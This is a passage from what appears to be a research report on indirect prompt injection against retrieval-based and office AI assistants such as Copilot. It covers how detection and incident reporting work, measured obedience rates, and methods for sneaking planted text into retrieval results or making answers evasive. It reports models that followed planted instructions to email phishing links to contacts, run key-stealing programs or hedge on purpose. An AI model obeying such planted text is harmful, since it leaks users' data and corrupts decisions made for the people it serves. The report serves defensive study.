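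Researchers found such crude text partly because of how they searched. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all looked for known phrases, most of them commands for a model to drop its instructions, so it is unsurprising that 99% of the instances in the largest count are attempts to override the model's task. Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because they may have missed reworded, disguised and non-English text. All three searches would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI. A site could also show planted text only to AI agents and send the archive's crawler an ordinary page.

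### How often models obeyed what was on the web

Khodayari and colleagues also tested a random sample of 100 different texts from those they had found. They took a page containing each text and asked 13 models to summarise it. Every model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted text instead of summarising.

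| Format of the page | Model obeyed | Trial ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML code stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response from the server, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, models obeyed the planted instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. With plain text, the three smallest models obeyed 8% of the time and the other groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. Khodayari and colleagues think the page's structure helps a model because it shows that the planted text is in a comment or an invisible element, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence.

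The errors complicate this comparison because HTML and raw responses were too long for some models, and a model that produces no answer cannot obey. Excluding the failed trials raises the rate from 1.1% to 1.4% for HTML and from 0.2% to 0.3% for raw responses. The small models obeyed most often and were the most sensitive to long inputs, so the full correction may be somewhat larger, but it is unlikely to close the gap.

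The plain-text rate is the most relevant to RAG because retrieval systems usually extract a document's text before indexing it. Even 3.9% may be too low for texts that the model received, because stripping out the HTML would have removed any of the 100 that came from headers or comments.

The closed-source models, which included GPT-5.4, flagged the planted text in about a quarter of their trials, and the small models did so in about 5%. In six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it.

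### Applications, manuscripts and recommendation buttons

People also plant text in documents that they send to institutions, which is closer to the benefits office's problem. Palo Alto Networks lists "hire me" prompts in CVs and attempts to influence reviews of academic papers among the earlier real-world cases. It also describes a personal website with a hidden instruction to rate its owner as extremely qualified. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 texts promoting job candidates, on 40 pages and 23 hosts. One instructed the model to give its candidate 10 out of 10 in every category and take five points off everybody else. They also give an example of text planted by recipients of applications, who want to catch applicants using AI. It instructs the AI to start the application with a phrase that reveals its use.

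The figure of 48 is a poor guide to how often applicants try this. They normally email a CV or upload it to an employer's system, and Common Crawl contains neither. A web scan also misses manuscripts sent to a journal and letters sent to a benefits office, and only the organisation that holds these files could search them. Planted text may well be more common there than on an average web page, because an applicant stands to gain from a favourable summary and can guess what the reader will ask. Retrieval is hardly an obstacle either, since a reviewer who uploads a manuscript for assessment puts any planted text directly into the prompt.

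Some companies use planted instructions to promote themselves. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) described instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt the company has written into the link. The prompt tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If the assistant has a lasting memory and complies, it may favour that company in later conversations. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and found that tools for the technique are freely available. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) wrongly gives the number of companies as more than 50.

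An employee might click such a button while comparing suppliers and later ask the same assistant which supplier to choose. Microsoft's count shows that ordinary businesses will plant instructions when doing so takes little effort and might bring in customers. But the instruction arrives in a link, as in SearchLeak, so these are not retrieval attacks. The count covers prompts and companies and doesn't show how many assistants changed their recommendations.

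### Getting past the search

A planted text in a large corpus has to compete for a place in the prompt. If the system gives the model k passages, a planted passage p gets in for a question q only when

sim(q, p) > s_k(q)

Here sim is the cosine similarity from section 1, and s_k(q) is the similarity between the question and the k-th best-matching genuine passage. Chang and colleagues call s_k the level of competition in the corpus. An instruction to send data to a stranger has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so on its own it ranks below the genuine documents about expenses.

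Their 11 test collections held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, the researchers added a single planted text and checked whether it was among the five passages returned. The instruction alone was never returned, so they added a prefix of about ten tokens. To find one, a program generated thousands of random prefixes, measured how close each brought the text to the question, kept the best fifth and generated similar ones. After 30 rounds, the resulting prefix got the text into the top five for nearly every question in most collections. With a commercial embedding model, this cost as little as $0.21 per question.

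Competition from other documents affected whether attacks succeeded, but the size of the collection made no clear difference. In the largest collection, s_k averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. An organisation with many good documents on a subject is therefore somewhat harder to attack on that subject.

The method requires the attacker to guess both the question and the embedding model. The guess about the question can be rough, because rewording it lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points in most collections. Guessing the right embedding model matters more, since prefixes built with a small Qwen model worked for only 10% of questions when the target used an OpenAI model. Chang and colleagues tested only vector search. Many products add a keyword search or a second model that re-orders the results, and an odd string of tokens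 might work less well against those products.

Real attackers use simpler methods. EchoLeak's long email relied on plain headings about common office topics. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their sites in search results so that AI agents would be more likely to find them. At least some attackers therefore already plan for retrieval, though these cases were on the public web, not in a company's files.

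### Tests from the search to the harmful action

Chang and colleagues next tested whether a system would act on the retrieved text. In a RAG test with 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Vicuna families, the planted text contained an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything. With most combinations of model and collection, a single planted text was enough for the attack to succeed on nearly every question.

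PoisonedRAG, the earlier experiment from section 1, reached a 97% success rate with five false texts per question. The number of texts seems to matter, since Chang and colleagues report that the same approach succeeded for 58% of questions with only one text, in a test on an older Llama model. Their own method matched that rate with a two-token prefix.

They also tested assistants that could search a mailbox, send email, look up contacts and run programs. The mailbox belonged to a user who had sent and received more than 50 messages in the Enron corpus, a public collection of real emails from the collapsed energy company. The researchers prepared ten questions such a user might ask and planted one email for each. The table gives the success rates for the version of the attack that combined the optimised prefix with the expected question. In the last row, several cooperating agents share the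 work.

| Aim of the planted email | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link into an outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
| Email a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run a program that steals access keys | 2% | 22% |
| The same program, with several agents | 80% | 36% |

GPT-4o almost never ran the program when it worked alone, but it nearly always sent the link to every contact. Chang and colleagues explain that it was less likely to act on overtly harmful text and more likely to carry out routine email tasks. With several agents, the one that ran the program received it from another agent and never saw the original email. The researchers suggest that it therefore treated the program as a harmless request. A company that splits work between agents could lose some of the protection it would get from the model working alone.

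The search was less of an obstacle in this small mailbox. Repeating the expected question before the instruction put the email in the top five results every time, except in the test with the phishing link in an outgoing email. GPT-4o and its smaller version are now old models, so their exact rates should not be applied to current assistants.

### Why the laboratory rates are so much higher

Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports another Forcepoint test, in which one hidden text took over an unguarded email summariser every time. The texts that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the web worked in 3.9% of plain-text trials. Retrieval cannot explain this difference, because both experiments gave the model the planted text directly. With a large corpus, the web texts would work even less often, because most would rank below genuine documents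 and not be retrieved.

Differences between models may explain part of this gap, but probably not most of it. Chang and colleagues' RAG test included a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the web trials included the closely related Llama 3.1 model of the same size as one of three small models. Those three models obeyed in about 24 of their 300 plain-text trials. Even if Llama accounted for all of these, it would have obeyed in only about 24 of its 100 trials, far below the rates near 100% that were common in the RAG test.

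The wording and the task probably matter more. The planted text in the RAG test was presented as coming from the only trusted source and supplied an answer to the question, so a model could follow it and still appear to be answering the question. A model that returns random numbers when asked for a summary is not doing the task at all. GPT-4o's results also suggest this, since it obeyed 98% or 2% of the time depending on what the email asked for. Researchers also know which system they are attacking and can revise a text until it works, while somebody who copies a line into a website usually never learns whether any model obeyed it.

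An attacker who studied a particular company's assistant could therefore expect to do much better than 3.9%, though perhaps not as well as a researcher who knows the embedding model and chooses the question. But a laboratory success rate only applies once someone has written such a text and put it in the right corpus, and no experiment shows how often people do that. We also can't get an incident rate by multiplying a laboratory rate by the 8 pages per million found on the web, because the laboratory attackers were careful, most of those on the web were careless, and none of these studies searched the private files to which the rate would apply.

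## Why might a successful attack go unnoticed?

A break-in usually leaves signs, such as a login from abroad, an unfamiliar program, or a file opened by someone who had no reason to open it. An attacker who steers an assistant with planted text may leave none of these. Any signs that do remain are easy to mistake for normal work or an ordinary model error, and the vendor holds some of them.

### What the attack leaves behind

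Copilot can only reach information that the signed-in employee may read, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025). If planted text makes Copilot open a file, the log therefore records it reading a file the employee was allowed to read. A merger contract opened for a question about annual leave would look strange to anyone who compared the file with the question. But EchoLeak could also take material that Copilot had already fetched for a legitimate question, which would leave no unusual file access in the log.

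A Copilot bug from early 2026 shows how little a permission check can rule out. Copilot was summarising employees' sent and draft emails even when the emails carried confidentiality labels that should have prevented this. In *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, Knutsson quotes Microsoft's assurance that this "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The bug involved no attack, and the assurance may well be accurate. But it would be just as accurate about the first half of a theft like EchoLeak, in which Copilot gathers data on the employee's behalf, because the breach happens only when the data leaves the organisation.

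Antivirus software is little help because it looks for malicious programs, and a planted instruction is just text that the office's own assistant carries out. The main evidence is therefore the document, and a person who opens it may see nothing wrong. Patil cites an attack called PhantomText, which hid text in standard document formats and succeeded 74.4% of the time across five major RAG frameworks. The hidden words would still be in the text that the software extracted, but someone would have to check it to find them.

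The document may also have been changed or deleted since the attack. An employee might delete the email, or someone with editing rights might alter a shared manual and restore the old wording a week later. In Patil's small test, on 500 passages, his defence failed against 17.5% of attacks by insiders who edited existing documents, though it stopped the other kinds he tried. He suggests storing a hash of each document, a short fingerprint computed from its content, so that later changes can be detected.

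Repeating the question is a weak test of whether an attack happened. Models usually choose their words partly at random, the vendor may have updated the model, and newer documents may have pushed the planted passage out of the search results. If the model obeys the planted text one time in five, an investigator who asks the same question five times will see nothing unusual about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If it obeys one time in twenty, that rises to about 77%.

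### Three outcomes at the benefits office

How visible an attack is depends mostly on what it does. The table compares three results of a planted sentence in a claimant's letter.

| Result | What the caseworker sees | Trace beyond the prompt and answer | Likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends claimants' data to an outside address | A normal answer, perhaps with a broken image | A network request containing the data | Routine web traffic |
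| It reports weak income evidence as complete | A confident answer | None | A model error or an outdated manual |
| It avoids giving a clear answer | A cautious, wordy answer | None | A gap in the claimant's file |

Only the data theft has to cross a network, and even then the office may not see the request that carries the data out. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) describes what appears to be SearchLeak, which researchers found before any known attacker did. Bing made the final request, so an office firewall would have recorded staff computers connecting to Microsoft, as they do all day. The exposed data included two-factor authentication codes. If a thief logged in with one, the office might notice but would probably blame phishing.

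The error in an eligibility answer can be very small. In one of Patil's examples, a figure in a document changes from $15,000 to $15,500. A caseworker who spots the mistake will most likely correct it and carry on, because assistants make such mistakes anyway. If the office wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant can appeal and somebody will reopen the file, but a claimant who is wrongly paid has no reason to complain and is also the person with a motive to plant the malicious text.

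Checking a random sample of errors would probably miss those caused by planted text. Suppose the assistant gives 202 wrong answers in a month, two of them because of planted text. A reviewer who examines 20 at random has about a 19% chance of picking at least one of those two, and must then recognise the cause.

### Answers that are merely unhelpful

The planted texts that researchers found on the web most often aimed to cause disruption, but most of the disruptive ones were crude, and a model that obeyed them would have produced obvious nonsense. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested a less obvious kind of sabotage, called a soft failure, in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*. The system writes fluently about the right subject but never firmly states the facts the user needs, perhaps citing a supposed conflict between its sources. In a hard failure, it openly refuses to answer or admits that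 it doesn't know.

The researchers' program prepares one document for each question. A language model drafts several versions, the target model answers the question with each of them, and a judging model scores the usefulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The program keeps the versions whose answers score closest to 3, rewrites them, and repeats this up to ten times. Answers scoring from 2.0 to 3.5 count as soft failures, and lower scores count as hard failures. The researchers used only questions that the system had answered well (4 or more) without the planted document. They also let it retrieve one extra passage so that the planted document did not replace a genuine one. The model therefore hedged even though the evidence for a good answer was still in its prompt.

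On three older open models, the attack caused soft failures for between 80% and 98% of questions, depending on the model and the question set, and hard failures for under 15%. A plain planted instruction to be evasive was much more conspicuous. On multi-step reasoning questions, it made one Llama 2 model refuse openly 79% of the time and produced soft failures only 16% of the time. Newer small models varied widely, from 41% soft failures for a Qwen model on the multi-step questions to 100% for a Llama 3 model on financial questions.

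A claimant can't normally query the office's internal assistant to refine a document in this way, so the more relevant results are for documents prepared on one model and used unchanged against another. Documents written for the smaller Llama 2 model caused soft failures in 71% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 67% with GPT-4.1 mini and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three are now old models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

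Filters did badly at detecting planted documents. One common method measures perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and flags high values. The chance that a random planted document scored higher than a random genuine one was 0.55 for general questions, 0.76 for multi-step ones and 0.20 for financial ones. Guessing would give 0.5. In the financial set, the planted documents tended to be more predictable than the real ones, so flagging unusually predictable text instead would have given 0.80. But Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues object that this would penalise some of the most reliable passages, and in a benefits office it would also flag people who had used AI to write their letters.

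GPT-4.1 mini both guided the attack and judged the results, which could have inflated the rates. When the researchers compared four judges on one set of questions, the rates ranged from 81% to 91%, so the effect doesn't depend on that one judge. Their claim that users would blame gaps in the corpus is plausible but less well supported. Four graduate students rated how useful the answers were, but their ratings don't show whether caseworkers would suspect tampering. A caseworker who knows that three clear payslips are in the file might well wonder why the assistant can't decide, but she would probably just read the payslips herself and report nothing.

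### Injection, hallucination or an old circular?

Even if a caseworker reports a wrong answer, its cause may be unclear. The model may have followed planted text, hallucinated (made up something no passage supports), or correctly repeated an outdated circular. All three can produce the same wrong answer, so an investigator often needs a record of the passages in the prompt to tell them apart.

Researchers have tried to trace wrong answers back to the texts that caused them. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a method that starts from a known wrong answer, retrieves the texts most likely to be responsible and judges each one. It repeats this until the top results contain no more suspicious texts. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught the Lie?* that RAGForensics works poorly when the planted text doesn't resemble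 the answer it causes. In four of nine attacks on a system using GPT-4o, it missed between 65% and 79% of the poisoned texts.

Their own method, RAGOrigin, ranks the corpus by similarity to the user's question and divides it into small groups. It reruns the question on one group at a time to check whether the wrong answer recurs, and stops once enough groups have produced a different answer. It then scores each text in those groups on its closeness to the question in the vector index, its similarity in meaning, and how strongly it pushes a model towards the wrong answer. A clustering program separates the high scores from the low ones. In the same nine attacks, RAGOrigin missed at most 1% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2% of genuine ones.

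Patil puts the chance of forensic identification at about zero unless the system records where each document came from, but he assumes this figure rather than measuring it. RAGOrigin suggests that it is too pessimistic for finding the attack text, though finding the text doesn't always reveal who added it. At the benefits office, identifying that person might also be easy, since the letter belongs to a particular claim.

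The method developed by Zhang, Xin and colleagues needs someone to report the wrong answer first, and their experiments concentrate on answers known to have been caused by poisoning. They say it also coped with noisy reports and a changing corpus, but it cannot find a poisoned document that has since been removed. It would probably also give a high score to an outdated circular that matches the question and leads to the wrong answer, so someone would still have to decide whether the text was an attack.

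### The missing entries in Copilot's audit log

Customers that do keep logs have to rely on the vendor to fill them in correctly. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging which file it had used. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he could cause this just by asking Copilot not to link to the file. He found the gap by accident while testing a product, and concludes that ordinary users had probably triggered it too.

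Korman reported the flaw at once, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. When he asked for a CVE number, Microsoft first replied that it issues these only when customers need to act. That contradicted its own policy. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) had announced CVEs for cloud services, and TechBriefly (2025) quotes the company's promise to issue them for critical flaws even if customers have nothing to do. When Korman objected, Microsoft answered that it had rated this flaw "important", one step below "critical". He accepts that this fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong, since customers may need to reassess their own risks. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

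These messages, as Korman relays them, are the only explanation from Microsoft in the accounts cited here. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* records the same rating and decision not to notify customers. The OECD entry on the flaw mentions no specific harm, but a missing log entry would stop a customer from finding any.

This logging fault almost certainly existed while EchoLeak was unpatched, a question section 2 left open. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury demonstrated the fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, and Korman could still reproduce it eleven months later. EchoLeak was unpatched from at least January to May 2025. Its planted text included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the hostile email, similar to the request that left Korman's log empty. A customer who searched the log for that email might have found nothing, though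 none of these accounts describes a test of the two flaws together.

After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros repeated Korman's kind of request and found the files listed correctly. This is only one test, but it suggests new entries are more reliable. None of the accounts mentions Microsoft restoring the old ones.

### Who holds the evidence?

A company investigating Copilot has to assemble its evidence from several places. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that the audit log deliberately contains only metadata, such as who used Copilot and when, and not the text of the prompt. Investigators get the prompts through Purview eDiscovery, a tool built mainly for legal and compliance searches. Office 365 for IT Pros also found Copilot's replies, partly in encoded form, in records stored in the user's mailbox, together with a list of the files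 consulted. The list doesn't show which passages the model read, so the investigator has to go back to the files, which may have changed since.

Microsoft runs the filters that check incoming text, so customers know only what it tells them about the filters' decisions. It was also best placed to see the outgoing requests in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and it can compare activity across customers. Microsoft identified the hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons partly from signals in Defender, its security product, whereas a single company might have seen one odd link. When Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that EchoLeak had not affected its customers, those customers had little evidence of their own to check the claim.

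The division becomes a bigger problem as logs expire. Customers learned of EchoLeak on 11 June 2025, about five months after Aim Labs built the attack. A company that kept network logs for 90 days would by then have lost those from before mid-March. None of the accounts cited here gives Microsoft's retention period for its filter decisions or for the requests its services make. An office that builds its own assistant can keep all these records itself, but only if its developers chose to store them before an incident.

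### Would stolen data surface anyway?

Large thefts often come to light without the victim's logs, because criminals demand a ransom, offer the data for sale or use it for fraud that customers notice. If attackers had been stealing whole mailboxes through a popular assistant for two years, many organisations would have leaked data with no sign of a break-in, and investigators would probably have looked for what the victims had in common. No such pattern has emerged, which is evidence against frequent, large thefts by this route.

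The lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence against occasional large thefts than against frequent ones. Suppose half of all large thefts surface, for example because the data goes on sale. The chance that ten thefts would all stay hidden is then about one in a thousand. But a leak is recorded as prompt injection only if someone traces it to the assistant, and stolen files look the same however they were taken. If investigators trace one in ten of the leaks that surface, each theft has a 5% chance of being recorded as prompt injection, and there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten would be. The other leaks that surfaced would be recorded as stolen passwords or as breaches of unknown origin. Thefts by a foreign intelligence service would be less likely to surface, because it would not put the data on sale.

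This argument hardly applies to attacks that alter a system's answers, because they produce nothing to sell. A claimant who gets a weak claim approved this way already has the money, and the only evidence may be a letter in the file and a summary that a caseworker believed.

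## Why might an attack that was noticed go unreported?

Suppose the benefits office finds the hidden sentence in a claimant's letter and works out how it affected the assistant's answers. Outsiders will learn of the attack only if the office tells someone, the account becomes public, and the published version names planted text as the cause. Each step reduces p, the share of noticed cases that reach the public (section 1). If half the remaining cases passed each step, one in eight noticed cases would be publicly recorded as prompt injection.

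### Two cases under six reporting rules

Whether the office has to tell an authority depends heavily on the kind of harm. For example, a planted document might make an assistant leak personal data about 200 people, or it might make the assistant give 200 people a wrong answer about their benefits without leaking any data.

Three American and three European rules might apply. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) covers federal agencies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will cover many organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and government once its final rule takes effect. Listed companies file Item 1.05 of Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The European rules are Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the NIS2 directive on the cybersecurity of essential and important services,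 and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act.

Each row of the table applies only to an organisation that the rule covers and that knows what happened. The SEC row, for example, applies to a listed company but not to a benefits office.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Case A: leak | Case B: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA | Threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of federal information or systems | One hour after the agency's security team identifies it | CISA; also Congress for major incidents | Usually only yearly totals | Report | Report in principle, if staff see it as a security incident |
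| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | "Substantial" cyber incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief | CISA | Anonymised summaries | Doubtful | Probably no report |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | SEC | Yes | Probably no report | Almost certainly no report |
| GDPR Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection authority | Not automatically | Report | Usually no report |
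| NIS2 | Incident that can cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National response team or other authority | If the authority sees a need | Possible | Possible if people lose a lot |
| AI Act Article 73 | "Serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 2 or 10 in the gravest cases | Market surveillance authority or EU AI Office | Not automatically | Possible, probably from December 2027 | Possible, probably from December 2027 |

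Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but organisations have no reporting duties under it yet. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect early in 2027. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The proposal includes state and local governments serving at least 50,000 people. The final scope may be smaller, since many commenters wanted it narrowed.

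The word "substantial" matters most for the two cases. National Law Review describes it as a judgement on the facts, which might depend on a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on safety, major disruption, or a significant compromise through a third party. A state benefits office could reasonably argue that a leak about 200 people is not substantial, and it would have a stronger argument for 200 wrong answers.

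### Why wrong answers mostly escape

GDPR most clearly covers Case A, because income details in the wrong hands put claimants at risk. Case B is less clear. GDPR counts unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach, so the office might have to report the attack if the wrong answers had changed claimants' files. If the assistant only told 200 people the wrong income limit, no personal data leaked or changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these rules, adopted in 2016, to require reports only for high-risk breaches and allow 96 hours to file them, which would produce fewer reports.

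FISMA has the broadest trigger of the six. It sets no minimum number of victims, and a threat to the integrity of information is enough, so Case B fits its wording. But the one-hour deadline starts only when the agency's security team identifies an incident, and a caseworker who gets a wrong answer is more likely to tell a supervisor or the IT help desk than the security team, if she tells anyone.

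The authorities that receive these reports also do not publish most of them. The exception is Item 1.05, whose filings are public, but few companies would think that 200 people's data matters to investors. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the Item 1.05 duty will continue alongside CIRCIA. Under FISMA, a leak of personal data automatically counts as a major incident once it affects 100,000 people, so the agency would normally report case A only to CISA.

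Other American laws would require many organisations to write to the 200 people in case A, and any of those people could go to a journalist. But the leak is too small for some public lists. California's attorney general receives copies of breach letters that go to more than 500 residents, and the federal health department's public list of medical data breaches covers those affecting 500 or more people. In Europe, an unnamed organisation's report to Spain's data protection authority, mentioned in section 2, reached the AI Incident Database, so a confidential report can leave a public trace.

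All these deadlines start when somebody knows, believes or judges something about an incident, so an organisation that never looks for planted text is unlikely to trigger them. GDPR also requires a company that processes data for others, as Microsoft does with Copilot, to tell its customers without undue delay once it learns of a breach. If Microsoft had found that EchoLeak exposed a European customer's data, it would have had to notify that customer. This makes its statement that no customers were affected somewhat more credible than an ordinary press statement, but the duty doesn't cover thefts that Microsoft failed to detect.

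### The AI Act and its moved dates

The AI Act fits case B best because it covers what AI systems do, not only lost data or disrupted networks. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* lists four kinds of harm that make an incident serious: death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect, as when an official relies on a wrong output. But a wrong output alone isn't enough, and a benefits office might conclude that 200 mistaken answers broke national benefits law without breaching any EU duty. Case A is more likely to count as serious, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

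The system must also be high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft guidelines from 2026 under which this depends on the system's intended purpose. An assistant designed to assess evidence of eligibility for benefits would probably qualify, even if a caseworker makes every decision. A general office assistant like Copilot probably would not, although the same caseworker might use it on the same letters. An office that repurposed such a product for eligibility decisions could take on the provider's duties without realising it.

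The provider has the duty to report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An office that bought its assistant would have to inform the supplier, which would then report. A case can go unreported because of this extra step, since the office holds the letter and the supplier may hold the logs.

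The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* sets the ordinary reporting deadline at 15 days after the provider, or sometimes the office using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes that a causal link between the AI system and the incident exists or is reasonably likely, and it may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could spoil later analysis of the cause. This restriction would help prevent the loss of evidence described in section 6, since a vendor that quickly changed its model or filters could make an attack impossible to reproduce.

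National authorities must pass every serious incident on to the Commission, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of reporting as an early warning system for market surveillance authorities. A researcher outside government would benefit only if those authorities chose to release cases or totals.

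The EU AI Act's reporting requirement for high-risk systems is unlikely to produce reports soon. The requirement, Article 73, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the 2026 Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. This most likely means providers have no high-risk systems to report on until those dates.

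The Act applies to an assistant in service before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public use are an exception, and providers and public authorities must bring them into compliance by 2 August 2030. A benefits assistant installed in 2026 and left largely unchanged might therefore produce no report under Article 73 before that date. Under the Omnibus, some reports also go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly when one company developed both the model and the system built on it. A researcher looking for cases would have to ask both the AI Office and the national authority.

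### Laws for the developers of frontier models

New laws on the most capable AI models do not fill these gaps because they regulate the developers of those models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, applies to similar developers. A benefits office or an ordinary company that connects somebody else's model to its files has not trained such a model, so neither law requires it to report an attack.

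The incidents SB 53 covers are also much more serious, such as the theft of a model's weights leading to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that injures people. Even if the model's developer also ran the assistant in case A, a leak about 200 people would fall far below that threshold. According to Latham & Watkins, the EU has a comparable duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who must report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities. This duty also leaves out most organisations that only use the models.

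### What the forms have room for

An organisation that reports an attack has to describe it in the terms used on a reporting form. CISA released a new form on 9 November 2026. It has questions on whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A planted instruction could be classed as hacking, because an outsider got past technical controls, or as social engineering, because the attacker used deceptive language, although it deceived a model rather than a person.

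The form also uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. MITRE describes prompt injection in ATLAS, its separate catalogue for attacks on AI. An official using ATT&CK could easily record that data left through a web service without mentioning how the attacker got the assistant to send it. Neither Mascellino nor MeriTalk mentions a question about AI on the form. An official could still write "prompt injection" in a free-text answer, but analysts would have to read the answers to find it.

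Coders face a similar choice with VERIS, the vocabulary behind the breach database in section 4, which sorts what went wrong into seven broad groups: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. One coder might classify EchoLeak as hacking, another might classify it as social because the attack began with a misleading email, and an organisation that had given its assistant too much access might record an error. Each choice is defensible, so a count of any one group would miss some cases.

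Similarly, OMB's yearly reports to Congress have sorted federal incidents by routes such as email or phishing, the web, and improper usage. These categories help an agency decide where to strengthen its defences, but case A could appear under email and case B under improper usage or "other". The label can also depend on how the incident was fixed or first noticed. If the office fixed case A by restricting what the assistant could read, its report might well describe a misconfiguration. An investigator who first noticed the outgoing data might write "unauthorised access". Without a separate field for how the attacker steered the model, a later search for prompt injection could easily miss these cases.

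We don't know how many reports this affects, because no one has published a count of the injections found by reclassifying a set of confidential incident reports. The clearest evidence that such labels can be wrong comes from the public databases in section 4, where software and human reviewers often disagreed about the category of an AI flaw. Organisations that file only a few reports a year probably label them no more reliably.

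### Flaws that vendors fix quietly

Vendors have their own reasons to publish little. The CVE system began with software that customers install and must update. When a vendor fixes a flaw in a cloud service on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so an advisory gives them nothing to do right away. The CVE programme allows numbers for such flaws, but vendors that number their own products have considerable discretion over whether to assign them.

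Microsoft's Copilot flaw EchoLeak received a CVE number, but the Copilot audit-log fault described in section 6 did not. Microsoft fixed that fault and had no plans to tell customers about it. Outsiders know about it only because the finder wrote a blog post.

A silent fix can also leave harm unnoticed, because customers who never learn that an assistant was vulnerable from, say, January to May have no particular reason to search the documents and logs from those months.

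Even if vendors issued a CVE number for every flaw, the total would not show how many victims there were. A serious incident may involve no product flaw that qualifies for a number. Only one of the eight entries in OWASP's first-quarter list had a CVE number.

Bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws privately, also keep some evidence from the public. Many programmes pay finders, or let them keep participating, only if they don't publish without the vendor's consent. Researchers who do intend to publish usually wait until the flaw is fixed, which can take months. But bounty confidentiality mostly hides demonstrated exploits, because the finder was testing the product rather than attacking a customer. It may help explain why the list of known flaws is incomplete but does little to explain the lack of known victims.

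### Who gains from publishing?

Where no law requires disclosure, an organisation can compare the costs. Let C be the cost of publishing, in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. Let q be the chance that the story comes out anyway, and E the extra damage from having concealed it. If the organisation considers only its own interests, silence is cheaper when

C > q × E

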